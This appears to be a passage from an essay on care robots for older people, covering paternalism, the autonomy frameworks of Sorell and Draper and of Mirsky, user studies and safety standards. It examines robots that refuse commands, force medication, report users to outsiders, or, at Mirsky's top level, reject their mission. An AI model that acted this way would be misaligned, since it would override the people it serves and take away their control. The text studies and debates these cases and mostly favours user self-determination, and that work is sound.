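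If Ruth forgets that she has taken her heart tablet and the robot withholds a second one, that is soft paternalism, because she doesn't realize she would be taking an extra dose. If she understands the risks of missing a dose and still refuses it, a robot that keeps pressing her is practicing hard paternalism, because her choice is informed.

A robot often can't tell which situation it is in. Let p be the probability that Ruth's choice is uninformed or not competent, H the harm that an override would prevent, and C how bad it would be to override a choice she was entitled to make. A soft paternalist counts the harm only if her choice is defective, and so overrides her when

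p × H > (1 − p) × C.

Suppose C is 10 and the harm from missing the tablet is 200. If p is 0.1, the two sides are 0.1 × 200 = 20 and 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the robot overrides her. But if it first asks whether she knows what she is refusing, and her answer lowers p to 0.01, the sides are 2 and 9.9, and it should leave her alone. A hard paternalist robot counts the harm whether or not she understands it, so it would override her in both cases. Nobody can measure C, and these numbers are only for illustration. The example shows why a soft paternalist robot should ask before it does anything stronger, and why it might still refuse a request that would probably kill her.

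### Sorell and Draper's framework

Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, set out a framework for the ACCOMPANY project's robot. It lists six values that a care robot's design should promote:

- self-determination, which they call autonomy: setting one's own goals in life and choosing the means;
- independence: carrying out those goals without other people's permission, help or resources;
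- enablement: having the means to reach one's goals;
- safety: being able to avoid pain and harm;
- privacy: pursuing one's goals unobserved;
- social connectedness: regular contact with friends and loved ones, and safe access to strangers one chooses to meet.

Self-determination doesn't require independence. Ruth may need a lift to get to lunch, but she has still decided for herself to go. When the values conflict, Sorell and Draper normally put self-determination first. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

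1. Younger adults may run their own lives, which includes making mistakes and taking the consequences.
2. Treating an older adult differently requires a reason that affects the ability to make decisions.
3. Stiff legs and ordinary forgetfulness are not such reasons, since younger people who have them keep the right to decide.
4. An older person who is not cognitively impaired therefore has the same right.
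5. Most of the risks this person takes lead to minor or survivable harm. If safety always won, little of the right would remain.
6. Self-determination should therefore normally come before safety, although a threat to life or of serious injury can outweigh it.

In Sorell and Draper's example, someone would rather be bruised for a week than stay seated or use a walking frame. The robot should let that person get up, and the user should be able to turn off its prompts about the frame. The exception is a case from Amanda and Noel Sharkey, in which a user tells a lifting robot to drop them over the side of a high balcony. Sorell and Draper would program the robot to refuse even if the request might be competent, because it could not normally tell whether it was. In the formula, H is so large that even a small p justifies refusing.

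On one view, a robot should not normally report on its user to outsiders without permission, although it may sometimes have to report a fall against the user's wishes. A sensor that detects an untaken tablet might alert the user, who is then free to decide whether to take it.

The framework covers only people with nearly complete cognitive function, which is a problem if the user develops dementia. Ruth could meet that condition in March and no longer meet it by November, while still living with the same robot. Someone then has to decide when the framework stops applying. It would be circular for the robot to treat her refusal as proof that she can no longer decide. A clinician should assess her ability to make each decision separately, because a person who can't weigh the risks of a medicine may still be able to choose when to go to bed.

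None of the six values covers people other than the user, either. If Ruth leaves a pan on a lit stove in a block of flats, she endangers her neighbours as well as herself. Turning off the stove to protect them is not paternalism, so her right to take risks with her own life is no argument against it. Under the framework, the robot can handle some of these cases without taking control away from her. If a bath overflows, Sorell and Draper would let the robot cut off the water and then ask the user, not an outsider, what to do next.

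Sorell and Draper take the objection from carers' duties more seriously. Ruth's daughter may have to give up work if Ruth breaks a hip, so it might seem fair to allow people fewer risks, and have the robot report more, the more they depend on carers. Sorell and Draper reply that their robot is for people with only moderate disabilities, and that carers who want information or a veto must generally justify it. This is a reasonable answer for someone like Ruth, who manages most of her day alone, but it hardly addresses the case of a man whose wife lifts him out of bed every morning and would have to do more if he fell.

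The framework is harder to apply to rehabilitation, because a robot that makes people practise walking may have to refuse to fetch things for them. Sorell and Draper suggest that the answer may depend on what the user agreed to when the robot arrived.

### Holding people to their own plans

Will Lowe's "enforcer", the companion that makes sure its owner finishes the antibiotics, extends this idea of agreement. Peltu and Wilks report that Lowe compared it to being tied to a mast. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. When they tighten the ropes, they go against what he wants then but follow his earlier instruction.

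The case for such a companion is strongest when the easy choice now causes harm later. Ruth may feel well on day four of a course of antibiotics and see no reason to continue. If she asked the robot on day one to keep reminding her until she finished the box, its nagging enforces her own plan. Lowe thought that a companion must be independent enough for its owner to treat their own rules as real constraints, but aligned closely enough with the owner's goals that the rules don't feel imposed. In *Identifying your accompanist*, Lowe argues that we should treat companions as others or as extensions of ourselves depending on which works better.

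Lowe's warning about rigid or outdated information also applies to the plans. Suppose that Ruth asks the robot in January to insist on her heart tablet, and by June the tablet makes her dizzy. If the robot keeps insisting, it is following a decision she made before she knew about the dizziness. Odysseus's plan was simpler because the danger lay in one stretch of sea and the crew knew when to untie him. Ruth's plan therefore needs an end date, a list of changes that would suspend it, such as a new symptom, and limits on how the robot may override her. She might allow three reminders and a call to her daughter but no blocked doors. The plan also has to be her own. Peltu and Wilks note that an enforcer could do severe harm if a state, an organisation or an individual with bad intentions imposed it.

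### Intelligent disobedience

Mirsky and Stone (2021) observe in *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics* that most research treats a good assistive robot as one that complies with commands. Guide dog trainers, however, teach dogs to refuse an order to cross when a car is coming, which they call intelligent disobedience. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, extends the idea to machines and describes what it could look like at six levels of autonomy, L0 to L5. This scale measures control and is separate from the three levels of competence.

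| Level of autonomy | Form of disobedience | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0, none | None on purpose | A factory arm stops because its motor is faulty |
| L1, support | Helps without being asked | A grammar checker corrects a serious error in a contract |
| L2, occasional | Ignores an instruction | A robot vacuum cleaner stops for a small animal after its user tells it to go on |
| L3, limited | Takes control from the human for a time | A surgical robot pauses a surgeon's stitching when it detects unexpected bleeding |
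| L4, full within constraints | Breaks a constraint | A car exceeds its speed limit because a passenger is having a medical crisis |
| L5, full | Rejects its mission | A farm-management system switches to a crop outside its mission |

Mirsky's scale is inconsistent about corrections at L1. It leaves the decision to the user, but the grammar checker in the example makes its correction even after the user has dismissed it. A robot that followed the rule would offer Ruth her tablet and let her refuse it, while one that acted like the grammar checker could slip the tablet into her porridge after she refused.

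To decide whether to disobey, the machine goes through five steps, which Mirsky developed with Peter Stone. With a robot guide for a blind person, they would go like this:

1. Global objectives: it has a standing goal, which is to keep its handler safe.
2. Local objectives: it works out what the handler wants now, which is to cross the road.
3. Plan recognition: it infers how the handler means to do so, by walking straight ahead at once.
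4. Consistency check: it compares this plan with both sets of goals and finds that a car is coming.
5. Mediation: it suggests another plan, asks a question or, if necessary, refuses to move.

A guide dog that refuses to step off the kerb when a car is coming disobeys at L2, and one that pulls its handler around an obstacle disobeys at L3. Few handlers would object to the dog's refusal at the kerb, because they don't know about the car, they share the dog's goal of staying alive, and they can cross a few seconds later. The disobedience is soft paternalism, like stopping someone from crossing Mill's bridge when they don't know it is unsafe.

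In a home, the same five steps can lead to hard paternalism. Marie, an invented 78-year-old, has leg ulcers that heal better if she moves around, so her nurse wants her to walk to the kitchen for her drinks. Marie finds walking uncomfortable and is afraid of falling, so she sends the robot. The robot's global objective is her health, Marie's local objective is a drink, and her plan is to stay in her chair. The consistency check finds a conflict between her plan and the global objective, and the robot can either suggest that they go together or refuse to fetch the water.

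Unlike the handler at the kerb, Marie has heard the nurse's advice. The harm builds up over weeks, so the robot has time to talk to her, and the conflict will recur with every drink. She may value comfort today more than a faster recovery. Mirsky's account assumes that the machine and its human teammates have fully aligned objectives and leaves ultimate control with the designers. That suits a road crossing, but Marie and her nurse disagree about the objective. If the designers have written "promote healing" into the first step, they have already decided the disagreement in the nurse's favour.

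Mirsky recognises part of this problem, noting that machines that take over control work mainly in navigation, where goals and rules are clear and sensors give quick feedback. In fields such as surgery and mental health, goals are harder to model and feedback comes late, which encourages designers to err on the side of compliance. The case of Marie's leg is more like these fields than like navigation.

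### How people judge robots that refuse, insist or report

Marie's case comes from a study for ACCOMPANY, *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey a command?* (Bedaf, Draper and colleagues, 2016). Focus groups in the Netherlands, Britain and France, 21 in all, discussed her case. The 122 participants were 55 older people, 30 informal carers and 37 professional carers.

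Most of the older people wanted the user to stay in control, even when others would think the user's decisions bad. One said of older people, "if they say 'no' it should be 'no'". All three groups found reminders useful, as long as they did not come too often or interrupt a thrilling film. Opinions on prompting Marie to walk were mixed, and some carers thought that pressure would only make people resent the robot. Some participants objected that she might become dehydrated if the robot refused to fetch water. The robot would then have to give in eventually, and Marie might learn to wait until it did.

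The participants were not entirely consistent. Many assumed that Marie had agreed to have the robot, and some concluded that she should put up with its nagging. Several informal carers would have taken the robot away from a user who ignored it. They also thought it should share data with the professionals, and an older participant pointed out that home carers already do. Carers worried that a robot that did too much would weaken people's ability to cope alone. The older people's groups never discussed this. Carers may see this decline more clearly, or older people may care more about who decides.

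Bedaf and colleagues collected opinions about a story and did not observe anyone living with a robot that refuses. The experiments in *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2023) have the same limit, but random assignment lets the researchers isolate what changes people's judgement. Participants read about a doctor who orders a nurse to make sure that an unwilling patient takes a medicine that would help but is not strictly necessary. Depending on the version, the nurse is a human or a robot, and either medicates the patient by force or disobeys the doctor.

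In the first experiment, 135 visitors to a Finnish library rated the nurse's decision on ten items, each from 1 to 7. They approved more of nurses who disobeyed the doctor and respected the refusal than of nurses who used force. They rated the robot about one point lower than the human when the nurse used force, but rated the two equally when the nurse respected the refusal. Three larger experiments, with 981, 267 and 500 participants, found the same pattern. It held when the researchers varied how competent the nurse seemed, whether the patient later died, and whether the supervising doctor was a human or an AI.

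Before the experiments, the team read a similar story to 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97. Many were so disturbed by the patient's loss of control that they forgot a robot was involved. Some thought force would be worse from a human, because a human would know what they were doing. Many others said a human nurse could at least explain the order or go back to the doctor and question it. A robot that can give its reasons and pass on an objection might reduce this disadvantage, but the experiments did not test one.

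Force is the most severe form of override, and the robot in the story either uses it or leaves the patient alone. The story also plays down the medical need. People might judge a robot differently if it only argued with the patient, or if the patient would die without the medicine. Laakasuo and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Vanderelst and Willems in which people's ratings varied with the patient's condition and with the type of override, which ranged from repeating a request to forcing the medicine on the patient.

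People may also trust a robot less if it respects a refusal. In *Ethics 4.0* (2023), people saw a human or robot carer who respected the patient's choice as warmer, but less competent and less trustworthy, than one who decided in favour of the patient's health. Ruth's daughter might approve of a robot that accepts a refusal and still hesitate to leave it in charge of the tablets.

### Whom the robot serves

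Whether people think a robot should obey also depends on who owns it. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports an online poll with 325 responses by the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank. The poll described Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who is too frail to fetch her own drinks and whose doctor has told her to stop drinking, and Jack, a severely obese man of 42 who has had a stroke and wants junk food. In both cases, more than three quarters of respondents thought the robot should obey at least sometimes if the patient owned it, but fewer than half thought so if someone else owned it.

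When the poll asked directly whether ownership should matter, respondents split evenly. The sample was self-selected, so we can infer little about the public from the percentages, but the shift between the two versions is large. It is also hard to defend, because alcohol does Emma the same harm whoever paid for the robot, and she is just as capable of deciding. Ownership might be a sign of an agreement, since someone who accepts a clinic's robot may have accepted the clinic's conditions. In that case, Emma's agreement is what matters, and who paid for the robot is only weak evidence of what she agreed to.

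Sloman warned against calling the user a companion's "owner" without examining who owns it. Researchers on SERA, the robot rabbit project, took up the warning because an assistive companion can serve several institutions at once. A clinic might prescribe it to monitor exercises, relatives might ask it for news, and a senior citizens' club might use it to announce events. The person it lives with will not welcome some of this, and its users may never have seen a list of its tasks.

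People who all want the best for the user can still ask for different designs. In ACCOMPANY's consultations, older people in Britain liked the idea of a monitoring camera, while informal carers there and care professionals in France preferred not to have one in the house. *Assistive technology design and development for acceptable robotics companions for ageing years* (Amirabdollahian, op den Akker and colleagues, 2013) reports that the project kept the cameras as sensors for the robot but did not share the images with anyone. This protected privacy but removed some of what the older people in Britain had liked.

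An insurer's interests can differ greatly from the user's. Suppose an insurer gives Ruth a robot and charges her more if she misses doses. Reporting a missed tablet may do nothing for her health, and if the purpose is to set her premium, it isn't paternalism. Before the robot arrives, Ruth should know who assigned each of its tasks, who receives its reports, and which tasks and reports she can turn off. The robot should also tell her at the time that the insurer has asked it to record whether she takes the tablet. If it instead says it is only thinking of her health, she doesn't get a fair chance to object.

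### Ruth says no

It is 8 a.m., and Ruth refuses her heart tablet. It has been making her dizzy, and she wants a clear head for lunch with her friend. She has talked to her pharmacist, can explain what a missed dose might do, and accepts the risk. Missing one dose is unlikely to kill her. The views lead to different instructions:

| View | What the robot should do |
|---|---|
| Simple obedience | Put the tablet away |
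| Soft paternalism | Check that she understands the risk, then accept her refusal |
| Hard paternalism | Keep pressing her, and call her daughter or doctor if that fails |
| Sorell and Draper | Accept her refusal, stop the reminders if she wants, and tell nobody without her permission |
| Lowe | Hold her to any plan she has made, unless the dizziness means that the plan is out of date |
| Mirsky | Compare her refusal with its standing goal, then suggest another plan if they conflict |

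Under Mirsky's five steps, what the robot does depends entirely on its standing goal. If the goal is to keep Ruth safe, the robot finds a conflict and might suggest she ask about taking the tablet after lunch. If she rejects that too, the steps allow it to go further. If the goal is to help her live as she chooses, it finds no conflict. Under the Andersons' duty-weighing rule, with the pharmacist's scores from earlier, the robot would call her daughter at noon. The off-switch result favours leaving the decision to Ruth only if she is less likely than the robot to be wrong about what is good for her.

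Ruth has given a reason for refusing the tablet, the reason fits the facts, and she has already spoken to someone qualified to correct her. This suggests that she understands her decision. The robot may have misjudged how well she understands, which is the best argument for calling her daughter. But a call would teach Ruth to hide her next refusal, perhaps by throwing the tablet away and telling the robot she took it. Marie does much the same when she tells her nurse that she is moving around more. The robot's record would then be false, which is dangerous if a doctor relies on it to adjust the dose.

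When a user refuses her 8 a.m. tablet because it makes her dizzy, and she understands what she is refusing, the robot should ask one question to make sure, record the dose as missed, and offer to ring the doctor about this, since a different tablet might suit her better. If she has agreed to let her daughter know about missed doses, the robot should remind her before it calls so that she can change her mind. If she refuses again the next day, it can repeat the offer to ring the doctor. But if she is confused at 11 a.m. and can't say what day it is, the robot can no longer rely on the understanding she showed at 8, and it should call for help even if she tells it not to.

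## Whether the levels form one scale and whether higher is better

To accept Ruth's refusal at 8 a.m. and call for help when she is confused at 11, a robot needs some skill in seeing and speaking, some knowledge of how she normally is, and her welfare as its aim. It is natural to picture the three levels as a staircase, with each step resting on the one below. The argument for that picture runs as follows:

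1. To act from concern for a person, a robot must learn about that person.
2. To learn on the job, a robot must arrive with a base of fixed skill.
3. Each level therefore contains the one below it, and the three form a single scale.
4. A robot higher on the scale can do whatever a lower one can and more, so it is better.

### Three awkward robots

Suppose a company designs a fall alarm wholly for its user's safety. The alarm calls an ambulance if it detects a hard fall and then no movement for 30 seconds, and it never learns anything. The concern belongs to the designers. The alarm follows a rule, like the robot that telephones Ruth's daughter at 8:20, so it isn't an example of concern without learning.

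A small change turns it into a real counterexample. Let the alarm estimate the probability p that the user has fallen and can't get up. If a call is worth 100 to her in a real emergency and a false alarm costs her 5, the alarm calls when

p × 100 > (1 − p) × 5,

which is whenever p is above about 0.05. It now chooses by her expected welfare and acts when nobody has asked, so it meets the definition of level 3, although its numbers have not changed since it left the factory. A robot can therefore act from concern without learning on the job.

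A companion robot that learns very quickly might work for a vitamin seller. Within a month it finds out that its user, Ruth, agrees to things when she is tired, so it brings up a vitamin subscription at nine in the evening. The robot ranks above a simple reminder device but is worse for Ruth, and it gets worse as it learns more. This refutes the claim that higher is better. It doesn't refute the claim that concern needs learning, because the robot has no concern.

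The last robot aims at Ruth's welfare but drops one glass in three. It ranks highest, yet the reminder device would be more useful to her. A defender of the ranking might answer that a robot with this aim would take its clumsiness into account. If a safe delivery has a value of 6 to Ruth and a broken glass has a value of −15, carrying the glass has an expected value of 2/3 × 6 − 1/3 × 15 = −1. The robot therefore leaves the glass on the counter, which is safe but means Ruth still has to fetch her own water.

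The claim that learning needs a base of skill is much better supported. Dautenhahn (2004), in *Robots We Like to Live With?!*, thinks a robot is unlikely to learn about its social surroundings efficiently from nothing. She proposes that researchers first study how people react to different robots, trainers then shape a robot's basic manners in a laboratory, and the robot adapts to a particular family last. The robots that learned to make tea and espresso through practice also started from human demonstrations.

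However, having a base of skill doesn't put a robot at level 1, where the skill never changes and the maker's test results stay valid. Someone who learns to run can still walk, but a robot whose skill changes no longer has the fixed skill that was tested. Its maker can freeze some skills and let others develop, which puts the robot at level 1 for some jobs and level 2 for others.

### Knowing the person

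The best reply in defence of a single scale is that the fall alarm responds to anyone who falls, so its concern isn't specific to Ruth. Effective concern for a particular person requires knowledge of that person. Dautenhahn argues for personalised companions because people differ in their needs, likes and personalities, so no single robot will suit them all.

Knowledge of the person can more than double the benefit of a robot's choice. Suppose Ruth comes home quiet after a funeral, and the robot can either suggest that she ring a friend or leave her in peace. Half of the people in her position would gain 10 from the call, the other half would lose 6, and being left in peace is worth 0 to everyone. A robot that can't tell which half Ruth belongs to does best by suggesting the call, for an average benefit of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2. One that can tell suggests the call only if it would help,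 for an average benefit of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Knowledge of Ruth would add much less if she were lying on the floor and couldn't get up, because nearly everyone in that position needs help.

The reply shows that concern often needs knowledge, but a robot can get knowledge without learning on the job. On the day of delivery, Ruth's daughter could type in that her mother likes to be alone when she is sad. Typed entries go out of date, though, and no family would think of everything worth typing. Over several years, a robot that acts from concern will therefore usually do better if it also learns. That is a good practical reason to combine levels 2 and 3, but it doesn't mean that either level includes the other. The vitamin seller's robot needs the same knowledge for its own purpose.

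The ranking is more accurate as two separate questions, whether the robot's competence changes after delivery and whether it chooses by the user's welfare:

| | Chooses by the user's welfare | Has another aim |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed after delivery | Fall alarm that weighs a missed fall against a false alarm | Ordinary robot vacuum cleaner |
| Learns on the job | Robot that learns when Ruth wants company | Robot that learns when Ruth will buy |

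Neither question measures how competent the robot is. The clumsy robot could belong in either box of the welfare column.

### Objections to level schemes

Older schemes have had similar problems. In 2012, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed many studies of "levels of autonomy" that the Department of Defense had funded. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, concludes that the studies were not much help to designers. A vehicle on a mission has no single level, because it performs several functions at once, and people and computers may divide each function differently and change that division an hour later.

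The task force also thought that planners had misread Sheridan's levels. He had offered them as a way to describe who is doing what at a given moment, but planners treated them as stages for engineers to work through. Designers then concentrated on the computer and neglected the people using it, and extra staff had to fill the gaps in the resulting machines. Even so, the task force found that the armed services were using too little autonomy.

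Ruth's home robot should keep to a fixed time for her heart tablet, learn to open the childproof cap, and decide what to do based on her welfare when it finds her on the floor. A single level for the whole robot would hide the differences between these functions, so it makes more sense to grade each job in a stated setting.

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, by Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, builds on the Board's report from a year earlier. The two are therefore not independent, but the article explains more clearly what a single number hides. "Autonomy" can mean self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, or self-directedness, freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than their engineers allowed, because a mistake would have been so expensive. The robot vacuum cleaner that sucked up a sleeping woman's hair had more freedom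 than its abilities justified. On a scale that merges the two properties, it is often unclear which of two machines ranks higher.

Bradshaw and colleagues add that even a thermostat seems autonomous if its task is narrow enough. It controls the temperature of a living room without supervision but would fail outdoors in Antarctica. Similarly, a caring robot that judges well what is good for Ruth might judge badly for a man with dementia, whose silence after a funeral could mean that he has forgotten it.

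Level schemes also imply that a higher level is better. Liu and colleagues offer their five levels of intelligence partly to guide further development, which is reasonable for researchers choosing what to work on, but a higher level isn't necessarily better for a family choosing a robot. As Bradshaw and colleagues point out, a household robot that does many things by itself changes its owner's work but doesn't eliminate it, because somebody has to set the robot's goals, watch it and correct it. A robot that does ten chores might take more of Ruth's attention than one that does two.

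A robot's level of ability is also a poor guide to how good a companion it will be. Dautenhahn observes that dogs can't read, write or play chess, yet have proved ideal companions for many people. Some also do practical work, such as guiding blind people. A home robot could rank near the bottom of most ability scales and still be good at what its owner bought it for.

### Autonomy as a design choice

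Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, reject the idea that a more capable machine has to be more autonomous. They write about software agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, and define five levels by the user's role. To show that the level is up to the developer, they take one agent with the same model, tools and surroundings, give it the same research request each time, and describe how it would behave at every level. A robot that can fill Ruth's weekly pill box could likewise do the job in five ways:

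| Ruth's role | How the box gets filled |
|---|---|
| Operator | She fills it, and the robot helps when she asks |
| Collaborator | They divide the work, and she can take over the robot's part at any time |
| Consultant | The robot plans and fills it, asking for her preferences as it goes |
| Approver | The robot fills it and turns to her only when it is stuck or before a step with serious consequences |
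| Observer | The robot does everything, and she can only watch or switch it off |

The robot's skill is the same in every row. Feng and colleagues conclude that "more autonomy does not simply mean a better agent". If Ruth wants to stay able to sort her own pills, she should be an operator or a collaborator. As an approver she would have less to do, but she might start approving without looking. Feng and colleagues see a case for the observer's role mainly when a user's involvement would make the result worse, or when the agent works in a closed environment where its mistakes can't affect anything outside.

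Their way of measuring autonomy partly undoes this separation, because it measures how much help a robot needs, which can differ from how much help it will wait for. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a user gives it more help in each round until it passes. Its level is set by the least help it needs to pass. A clumsy robot designed to work alone would fail the early rounds and get a low grade for autonomy, even though in Ruth's kitchen it would handle the pills, and spill them, without consulting anyone.

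Feng and colleagues nevertheless make a good case that levels are useful to people who can't inspect a machine. They propose that an outside body test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate with particular tools in a particular environment. Evaluators could then focus on long-term planning in agents that work alone, and on the timing of questions in agents that consult their users.

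The three levels can help a buyer in the same way. Ruth's daughter can't read a network's weights, but she could learn from a label whether the robot will change after delivery and what it aims at in each job. Letters or colours would work as well as numbers, because the label's usefulness doesn't depend on level 3 being above level 2.

### Control or training

Long before home robots were on sale, researchers disagreed about whether people want a machine that learns. Dautenhahn restates a 1990s debate between two human-computer interaction researchers, Pattie Maes and Ben Shneiderman. Maes wanted software that works like a personal assistant, becoming more effective as it learns its user's interests and habits. Shneiderman objected that such software takes control away from people and makes the computer unpredictable. He preferred programs that users operate directly and whose behavior they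 can always predict.

Dautenhahn describes the choice for robots as one between machines under our total control and machines with their own agendas that we can train and that get to know us. She treats these as the ends of a range, with different points on it suiting different uses. Both sides of the original debate assumed that a machine that learns gives its user less control. This is true of a robot that draws its own conclusions from Ruth's late mornings, but less obviously true of one that Ruth teaches.

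Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, tested something close to this. Sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's actions and their results. They recruited 21 people aged 18 to 34 at an American university, 18 of them women, and described four versions of the same one-armed household robot. After reading about each version, participants answered six questions about how much control, choice and responsibility they would feel they had. From the answers, Yang and colleagues built a statistical model, which gives these scores out of 5 for someone who has not expressed trust in outside operators:

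| Version of the robot | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|
| The user steers it remotely | 3.4 |
| It learns from the user's demonstrations and then works by itself | 2.5 |
| It works by itself with the manufacturer's program | 1.5 |
| A professional steers it remotely | 1.4 |

Handing control to an outsider lowered the score more than letting the robot act alone did. Users kept much of their feeling of control with the robot that learned from them, which counts against the assumption Maes and Shneiderman shared. For people who trusted the professional, the model's score for remote operation rises to 2.6, about the same as for the robot they taught.

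However, the two robots differed in more than who taught them. Participants read that they could take over the teachable robot with a controller whenever they were dissatisfied, and that the manufacturer's robot might start chores without a command. Some of the gap between 2.5 and 1.5 may therefore come from the controller or from a dislike of unrequested chores. An experiment could isolate the effect of who taught the robot by giving both robots a controller and making both wait for commands.

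### How the task changes what people want

Yang and colleagues also asked participants to rank the four robots for household tasks, and analysed the rankings for six tasks. For watering plants and fetching the mail while the user was away, participants preferred the two robots that worked by themselves. For feeding the dog or playing a board game with the user's ill mother, they most often ranked the robot they steered themselves first. Some wanted a human in control even if that person was a stranger, and one compared this to hiring a pet sitter. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicine for the user after surgery, the robot the user steered came first by a wide margin and the manufacturer's robot came last.

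*How People's Perception on Degree of Control Influences Human-Robot Interaction* (Chanseau, 2019) reports an exception to the apparent rule that people want more control as the risk rises. Chanseau ran three questionnaire studies to find out which tasks people regard as critical, then had participants interact with a robot in person. They generally wanted robots to be more autonomous but also wanted to keep control of most tasks. For cognitive tasks, they preferred to give instructions whether or not the task was critical. For critical physical tasks, they preferred a fully autonomous robot, even though they felt less in control, because the work seemed faster and smoother than when they had to keep instructing it.

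The two results may fit together. With the child's snack and the medicine, the main danger is choosing the wrong thing, so people would want to make the choice themselves. That danger is gone once the robot is carrying the right box across the room. Yang's participants also only imagined guiding a robot arm to a medicine bottle, so they didn't feel how long it takes, although a few worried they would be bad at it. Ruth might well want to choose the box and let the robot carry it.

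People who depend on a robot for a basic need know well how much effort it takes to control. *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) tested a robot arm that fed pieces of fruit on a fork to ten people aged 28 to 57 with limited movement, mostly from spinal cord injuries. In the low-autonomy version, the user chose the angle at which the fork speared the fruit, the angle at which it approached the mouth, and when it approached. Three other versions each automated one of these choices. Participants tried each automated version twice, once without an error and once with a deliberate error from which the robot recovered. Another eight people with impairments watched videos of the same trials.

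Neither group showed a statistically significant difference between the versions. With so few participants, that is weak evidence that people don't care. The partly automated versions also left most decisions to the user, and participants did not find them less effort than the low-autonomy version. The result is a reason to be cautious about automating a job piece by piece, since the user may lose some control without saving any effort. It does not show that people would reject a robot that did the whole job well.

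The six participants with the most severe impairments gave significantly higher scores on the questions about control and effort. One of them said he wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything else except its speed. Another participant, who already used a robot arm with no autonomous functions, estimated that he would need about 45 minutes to bring one piece of fruit to his mouth with it. The trials averaged a minute and a half, so for him a more autonomous robot makes it possible to eat by himself.

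On average, participants would also tolerate failures in picking up the food about 30% of the time and in bringing it to the mouth about 25% of the time. One suggested that the robot should work alone until something went wrong and then ask him how to proceed, which would give the user control when it is worth the effort.

### Initiative, and what preferences can show

A robot that acts from concern must sometimes act before anyone asks, so it matters whether people welcome initiative. An article in The Conversation describes a study in which participants chose how a cleaning robot should start work. They could switch it on themselves, tell a companion robot to switch it on, or let the companion do so when it detected that the room needed cleaning. Most chose the last option. Participants who were more anxious about robots or had a stronger wish to be in control expected more initiative and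 were more willing to delegate.

This result is surprising, and the article suggests that people have grown used to devices that act partly by themselves. Another possibility is that the people who most like order want a clean floor without having to think about it. The study covers only vacuuming, where little is at stake, so people may not feel the same about a robot ringing their daughter. A follow-up paper, *How does peoples’ perception of control depend on the criticality* (2019), calls the study preliminary.

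The wider research shows no steady trend in either direction. *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction* (Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues, 2026) reviews 22 studies of how robots affect people's sense of agency or self-determination. Five covered robots that adapt to the user. Children playing an educational game about diabetes felt more self-determined with a personal robot that offered them choices and acknowledged their mood, but a tutoring robot that adapted its explanations made little difference. In one study, people who work alongside robots felt more self-determined when they got help as needed than when they got constant help or none. Most of the studies were short, and hardly any tracked how a robot affects someone's life as a whole.

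Even a large and consistent set of preferences would not settle which level is best for the user, because what people prefer can differ from what is good for them. Control may itself be good for people. Yang and colleagues cite research linking a stronger sense of control to better physical health and wellbeing in older adults. Part of this link may exist because good health gives people more control over their days. But if losing control does harm Ruth, a robot that acts from concern has to take that harm into account. Suppose filling her pill box for her would benefit her by 3 in saved trouble but harm her by 4 in lost control over her medicine. The level 3 robot should then leave the box to her and help only when she asks, which puts it at the lowest level of autonomy on Feng and colleagues' scale.

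## What laws and standards ask at each level

A robot that could fill Ruth's pill box without a mistake may still not be allowed to do it. Eide and Holt insist on this distinction between capability and permission. A robot keeps its capability from house to house, but its permission depends on where it works, whom it serves, what the law there requires and who is supervising. Feng and colleagues similarly separate ability from autonomy.

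Eide and Holt argue that permission should be harder to get as autonomy increases, because a robot working alone can repeat a mistake for hours before anyone notices. They also claim that a remotely steered robot can cause harm only when its operator does, but they overlook mechanical faults, such as a worn gripper that drops a pan no matter who is steering.

No law or major standard bases permissions on the three levels. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* criticises ISO 8373:2021, the international vocabulary for robotics, for giving little guidance on how to assess autonomy, which leaves American legislators to define robots by their shape. A bill about humanoids could therefore cover a robot that only waves but not a wheeled one that hands out medication.

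### Safety rules for a robot that stays the same

The main international safety standard for robots like Ruth's is ISO 13482. Its 2014 edition was the first to set safety requirements for personal care robots, according to BSI, the British standards body. ISO registered the final draft of a second edition for approval in July 2025, and it was still in the approval phase in June 2026. The draft covers service robots in personal and commercial use, but not industrial or medical uses. It addresses the conditions for physical contact with people and functional safety, which means that protective functions such as an emergency stop work when needed. CEN's *prEN ISO 13482* (2024), the European version of an earlier draft, has no requirements for carrying people, so a robot that carried Ruth to bed would need to be covered by other rules.

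Eide and Holt say such standards test a robot's physical behaviour, such as how hard it hits someone and whether it stops. They object that the standards don't cover whether a robot recognises the limits of its authority or copes with an ambiguous instruction. Their objection is slightly unfair to the 2014 edition, which has a clause on hazards from incorrect autonomous decisions. But that clause leaves the maker to work out which wrong decisions matter, so Ruth's robot could pass every test of force and braking and still bring her the sleeping pills.

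In both the European Union and the United States, medical device law applies to robots with a medical purpose, which depends mainly on what the maker declares. The EU definition includes compensating for a disability, so a feeding arm for people with spinal cord injuries would probably qualify. A robot sold for company and fetching usually would not, even if an owner uses it to fetch heart tablets. If its maker began to advertise that it detects irregular heartbeats, the same robot could become a medical device. A robot that resembles a soft toy can also be a medical device, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classed Paro, a furry robot seal, as one in 2009.

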